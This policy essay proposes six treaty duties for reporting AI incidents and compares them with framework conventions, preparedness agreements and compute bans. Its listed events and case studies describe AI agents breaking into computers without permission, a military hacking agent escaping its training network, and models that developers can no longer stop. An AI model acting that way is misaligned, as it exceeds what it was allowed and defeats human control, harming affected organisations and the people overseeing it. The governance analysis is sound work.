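- Contact point: "Each party shall keep an office that can send and receive AI incident notices at any hour, and shall answer two unannounced test messages a year within two hours."
- Reports at home: "Each party shall require frontier developers in its territory, under penalty, to report a listed event to a named authority within 72 hours of discovering it."
- Notification: "A party that learns of a listed event shall notify every state that the event may affect within 24 hours, or every party if it cannot tell which states those are."
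- Queries: "A party that receives a query with evidence of a listed event shall acknowledge it within 24 hours and answer it within ten days."
- Yearly summary: "By 31 March, each party shall report the listed events of the past year and name the developers it questioned, even if nothing occurred."
- No penalty for reporting: "No party shall penalise another state, or that state's companies, for having made a report."

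An annex would name the listed events:

- An AI system enters another organisation's computers without permission.
- Someone steals the weights of a frontier model.
- A developer can no longer stop a model that is running outside its own systems.
- A model in public use gives someone substantial help towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

The first event on this list is based on the break-ins of 2026. The other three resemble the events that Gomez and colleagues would escalate immediately, before anyone confirms harm. States would disagree about what counts as "substantial help", but a list that left out weapons would be hard to defend. The duties cover only civilian systems because powerful states have refused to go further.

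| Duty | Closest precedent | Acceptable? | Checkable? | Effect on behaviour | Likeliest objector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact point | UN cyber directory | To nearly all | Yes | Small but immediate | Small states |
| Reports at home | Shipping treaties | To most | The law is, obedience is not | Large in host states | United States |
| Notification | Health regulations | More to users than to hosts | Rarely | Large if hosts comply | United States, China |
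| Queries | Health regulations, chemical convention | With limits | The speed is, the truth is not | Depends on the evidence | China |
| Yearly summary | Chemical declarations | To nearly all | Partly | Small | Small states |
| No penalty | Health regulations | More to hosts than to users | Partly | Uncertain | Australia, EU |

The last column is guesswork, based on what governments have said and done so far.

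### An office that answers

Most governments already have a contact point for serious cyber incidents. The UN opened a directory of these contacts in May 2024, and more than 120 countries had named theirs by October 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025). About 70 UN members had not. *Global intergovernmental points of contact directory*, by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), suggests that these states may lack awareness or capacity, which would be a more hopeful explanation than opposition.

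Testing a contact point takes little effort. UNIDIR (2023) describes "ping" tests, which measure how long an office takes to answer a test message, and warns that contact details go out of date. The UN ran a ping test in December 2024, which Digital Watch describes as a success.

Small states reasonably complain about workload. In a 2026 debate recorded in the UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, Vanuatu supported the directory but pointed out that the same few officials often have to run every such channel. It asked for consistent contact points and no duplication. An AI agreement could meet this request by letting states name their existing cyber contact.

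In the same debate, Argentina's delegate said that ping tests alone would not make the directory succeed, because states also need enough confidence in it to use it in a real incident. An office could pass a simple ping test with an automatic reply and still leave a real warning unread, as Services Australia did for 36 hours. A better test would describe an invented break-in and ask the office to find the owner of the affected server.

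### Reports from developers at home

Most of the set depends on the duty to require reports at home, because a government can pass on only what it has been told. The shipping treaties work the same way, since each flag state writes the captain's duty to report into its own law. The draft sentence has the four parts that a reporting rule needs to count as complete in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. The EU's data protection law already combines a 72-hour deadline with a named authority and fines.

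The same survey suggests the duty would change what many governments do. Australia has 45 provisions on general-purpose AI and the UK has 44, but only two in each country concern serious incidents. Israel has eight provisions, and three of them concern serious incidents.

The World Internet Conference index checks whether a country has an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and published government records of handling specific AI incidents since 2024. The last check is the most useful because it gives outsiders evidence that the government applies its law. A country can pass the first two even if nobody uses the channel or follows the law.

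The United States would probably object most. Congress would have to pass a law, or the federal government would have to rely on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which don't cover most break-ins. States without frontier developers would have to change almost nothing, much like states without chemical plants under the chemical weapons treaty.

### Notices to other states

The health regulations apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate, and they already require notice of a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria partly because officials can rarely determine it at the start. The draft also leaves out intent, so a government would have to report that an AI agent had broken into a foreign server before anyone knew whether a person had told it to.

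Stolen model weights are the hardest item for a host state to report. Its rivals would learn from the notice that a valuable file had been stolen, and the thieves might learn that police were looking for them. Negotiators would probably have to allow a short delay, perhaps a week, which the government would then disclose in its yearly summary. American securities rules already let public companies delay disclosing a cyberattack for national security reasons.

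Other states could rarely check whether a host state was meeting its duty to notify. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers are usually the only ones who can see a dangerous event before it causes harm, and that they have the least reason to report it. Notification is therefore the most valuable duty for states that rely on imported AI, and also the easiest for a host state to evade.

### Queries and the yearly summary

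The query clause combines two deadlines that many governments already accept. The health regulations give a state 24 hours to respond when WHO asks about an outbreak, and the chemical weapons treaty gives a state ten days to answer another party's request for clarification. China and the United States might suspect each other of using queries to learn about a rival's models. The draft therefore requires evidence, such as a server log with times and addresses.

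A government cannot answer a query if nobody has kept the necessary records. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), which examines that year's agent incidents, argues for a common definition of a reportable incident, a preserved record of the evidence, and agreed terms for independent access to it. The draft includes only the definition. A government could truthfully reply that its developer had deleted the logs, so the domestic law should also require developers to keep them for at least about a year.

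States would find the yearly summary easy to accept, but it would probably have little effect, like the voluntary returns under the biological weapons treaty. It would mainly be useful for showing which states file nothing or question no developers.

Negotiators could borrow from the OECD's common reporting framework for the form. Its definition of an incident, quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, includes breaches of "applicable law" on fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. Those laws differ between countries, so totals based on the definition would not be comparable. The summary should therefore count only the listed events. China is not an OECD member, so more states might accept the form if it had another name.

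### Protection for those who report

When South Africa promptly reported a new COVID-19 variant, other countries suspended flights from it, although the International Health Regulations were meant to discourage excessive restrictions. A similar clause for AI would have similar weaknesses. Other states can see that a government has banned a product, but not whether it was responding to the danger or punishing the state that reported it.

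The clause also needs clear limits, because some states would reject a rule that let a company escape punishment for a break-in by reporting it. Australia, which is considering criminal liability for developers whose models do harm, would not accept such a rule, and neither would the EU, which can fine companies that break its AI law. The draft forbids punishment only for "having made a report", so a court could still punish the break-in, and a government could still block a dangerous product. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points to a related rule in the EU's code of practice that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

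Such narrow protection may not persuade many companies to report. The experts whom The Future Society convened in December 2025 thought that punitive rules discourage disclosure, purely mandatory systems attract low-quality reports, and purely voluntary ones miss serious harm. They found no single solution. Making reporting less damaging for those who report should still help somewhat, as it did in the earlier model of outbreaks.

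### Four cases

Suppose that every state involved is a party, and that each company and government obeys but uses all the time it has.

| Case | What other states would learn | From whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal breach | What the agent did and whether the weakness was still open | The United States, telling Australia | By day 58, not day 83 |
| Theft of model weights | Which model is loose and what it can do | The host state, telling every party | Within four days of discovery |
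| Gradual psychological harm | Nothing | – | – |
| Military AI accident | Nothing | – | – |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have had to tell an American authority by 15 August, and the United States would have had to tell Australia a day later, 25 days before OpenAI's email. The message would also have gone to a tested office. OpenAI would not have discovered the breach any sooner.

According to Information Age, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The rule would not have covered this attempt, because failed attempts are not listed events. Even if the institute had noticed it in June, the query clause would not have obliged the United States to answer questions about it. Negotiators could let states ask about failed attempts too, but then each host state might receive thousands of queries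 a year.

In the theft case, someone copies a frontier model's weights from an American developer, which notices three weeks later. Under the draft, the developer would then have to report the theft within three days, even if no one had been hurt. Every party would hear about it a day later, because the copy could be anywhere. Cloud companies could then watch for customers running the model, and security agencies could prepare for attacks that use it.

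The notice would not recover the stolen weights, and it might never come, because copying leaves the original in place and the developer might not detect the theft. If the thieves worked for a government, that government would know where the weights were but would almost certainly say nothing, even if it had agreed to give notice.

Psychological harm is missed for another reason. It could well count as an incident under the OECD's definition, which covers a series of events that harms the health of groups of people, but there is no moment at which a 72-hour clock could start. Gomez and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations, which found that fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to leave users less able to act for themselves. The rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

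The yearly summary could have a voluntary line for such rates, with a note on how each developer measured them. This could start to build the record that regulators would need to recognise an abnormal rise, though it would not protect anyone directly. Gomez and colleagues expect building that record to take sustained work across several companies. Until it exists, this harm is mainly a matter for national regulators.

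In the military case, suppose an army's hacking agent leaves its training network and shuts down a port's computers in a neighbouring country. A civilian agent that did this would trigger an immediate report, but the army's government does not have to notify anyone. If the neighbour asks, the government can truthfully reply that no civilian developer was responsible. That reply would be worse than silence because it would send investigators elsewhere.

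Rivals have accepted a duty to report military accidents before. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. The duty was narrow and bilateral. The new channel between Washington and Beijing would suit a similar duty for military AI accidents better than an agreement with 150 parties.

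### Three rival designs

Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, propose starting with a broader treaty, a framework convention in which states first accept general commitments and later make them specific through protocols. They worry that the United States and its allies will otherwise adopt one set of AI rules while China leads developing countries towards another. They also think detailed rules written too early could bind states for decades to a poor understanding of the technology.

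The risk is that the protocols take effect late or never. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. The Montreal Protocol took effect only four months after the ozone convention. Villalobos and Maas therefore want a hybrid treaty, with specific duties from the start wherever states already agree. It would also list the protocols that states must negotiate next, perhaps with deadlines, and could reserve some markets or AI benefits for states that comply.

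The six duties could serve as the specific part of such a treaty. Villalobos and Maas are more ambitious and think states may already be close to agreeing on "red lines", such as a ban on highly advanced systems that can plan far ahead. The texts governments have signed since then support sharing information more than they support bans.

Another design comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for emergency preparedness agreements between national AI safety authorities. These would cover incident reporting, model registration, "tripwires" (warning signs that set off a planned response) and contingency plans. An international body would make sure that every state adopted a minimal set of measures.

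The scientists argue for going further because a catastrophe could happen at any time, and a report is of little use if nobody has decided how to respond to it. The six duties leave this gap because they end when the report is received. But registration and tripwires would require more of the United States and China, and the statement also suggests making market access conditional on meeting global standards. Denying access would be compatible with the no-penalty clause only if it punished the failure to meet the standards and not the report that revealed it.

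The most demanding proposals would stop some AI development altogether. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². Groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in monitored buildings. At the speed per chip assumed earlier for a long training run, the largest unmonitored group would reach the ban's threshold only slowly:

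10²⁴ ÷ (16 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ per second) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years

It would reach the monitoring threshold in about 18 days, so small groups could still break the reporting rule unnoticed, but hardly the ban.

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI. They argue that nobody knows how to give human goals to an AI far smarter than people, and that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They admit that their agreement would mean giving up useful technology, end the United States' lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also say that the political will for it does not yet exist. The ban would cover new models trained on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. Today's best models overtook DeepSeek-R1 long ago.

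Proposals of this kind disagree on where a ban should start. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them and finds that only four set a threshold, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations, a thousandfold difference. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, prefers a conditional treaty. Developers above a computing threshold would have to pass audits, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause their work if the risk became unacceptable. The group would ideally like the treaty to cover military models, and says it needs both the United States and China to be effective.

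Such limits would be difficult to check with current technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals rely on tools that are not yet ready, such as meters inside chips and mathematical proof that a training run obeyed the rules. Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, which is more than the chemical weapons treaty requires of most factories.

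The case for a ban depends mainly on how dangerous one thinks the next models are. If one of them could permanently escape human control, a duty to report the escape within 72 hours would be almost worthless. Someone who expects serious but recoverable accidents has more reason to prefer duties that the United States and China might accept now.

### Could a weak floor displace stronger rules?

A government that has accepted six easy duties may use them as an excuse to refuse harder ones. Villalobos and Maas raise this problem with framework conventions, though they favour one. They write that some states may treat the minimum as a maximum, and that a weak treaty could create an illusion of regulation that "drowns out" better solutions. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would require states to report large training runs in advance and hand over the training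 code. It advises against taking smaller steps first, on the grounds that the danger is already too great to wait.

American state law offers some evidence of displacement, since New York replaced most of its early warnings with California's narrower definition. The total change also fell in the five-state example when a state that could have accepted more settled for the minimum.

Supporters of a minimum can reply that sharing information comes before accepting limits. *The Closing Window* (2026), which argues that governments should keep the ability to halt AI development, recommends that the United States and China exchange information about data centres and AI capabilities. It argues that this would prepare for later verification and help each side judge how close the other is to something dangerous. Scher and colleagues also describe reaching their proposed ban in stages, so even supporters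 of strict limits disagree about small steps.

This reply is plausible but unproven, since the ozone agreement grew much stricter while the climate convention struggled to. The wording of a minimum agreement can reduce the risk. A short agreement about incident notices is harder to mistake for full regulation of AI than a convention full of broad principles. It could also bar parties from weakening their existing reporting laws when they join, much as some trade agreements bar governments from relaxing environmental laws to attract business. Neither precaution would stop a government from declining the next agreement.

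### Could it protect negligent states?

A state could answer every test message, pass a law it never enforces, file an empty summary each spring and still claim to be a responsible AI power. Experts at The Future Society's meeting similarly criticized incident plans, many of which exist only on paper. They also warned that without enforcement, reporting only gets incidents documented faster.

But membership can also expose a negligent state, because it requires the state to make statements that others can check. Syria's incomplete chemical weapons declaration did not stop its attacks, but it gave inspectors gaps to investigate and other states grounds to suspend some of its rights. If a country known to have several AI developers submitted a summary that named none, other states would likewise have reason to question it.

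The protection works best where outsiders have other evidence. It would be weak against a closed country whose developers serve only domestic customers, and an empty summary might provide cover there. It would help a little to publish the results of test messages, the dates of replies and the list of missing summaries, and to state plainly in the agreement that membership does not certify any country's AI as safe.

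### Could the warning arrive too late?

The draft would allow a warning to reach a state four days after the developer discovers an event. Harmful software can spread much faster. In January 2003, the Slammer worm infected most vulnerable computers within ten minutes. The Future Society reports a broader worry that responding to some serious AI harms after the event may be inadequate, however quickly they are detected.

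The deadlines are the easiest part to fix. If an event is still in progress, a rule could require the developer to telephone its own government and the affected state at once, and fill in the details later. Ships' captains already have to report "without delay". *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that health, nuclear and infrastructure agencies share advance commitments to notify and coordinate, compatible procedures, and a standing place to meet, rather than perfect prevention. For example, the nuclear agency's standard scale for classifying incidents lets officials in different countries understand a warning without first debating its terms.

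Rehearsing the duties would matter as much as wording them well. Experts at The Future Society's meeting noted that aviation and nuclear safety rely on regular, compulsory exercises, while many organisations have never tested their plans for an AI incident. A yearly exercise with a simulated runaway AI agent would show whether a contact point could reach a hospital or a power company at night.

A practised system could probably protect many of the places that harm has not yet reached if it spreads over a day or two. When harm spreads in minutes, protection depends mostly on the developer already being able to contain its models and shut them down, which none of the six duties requires.
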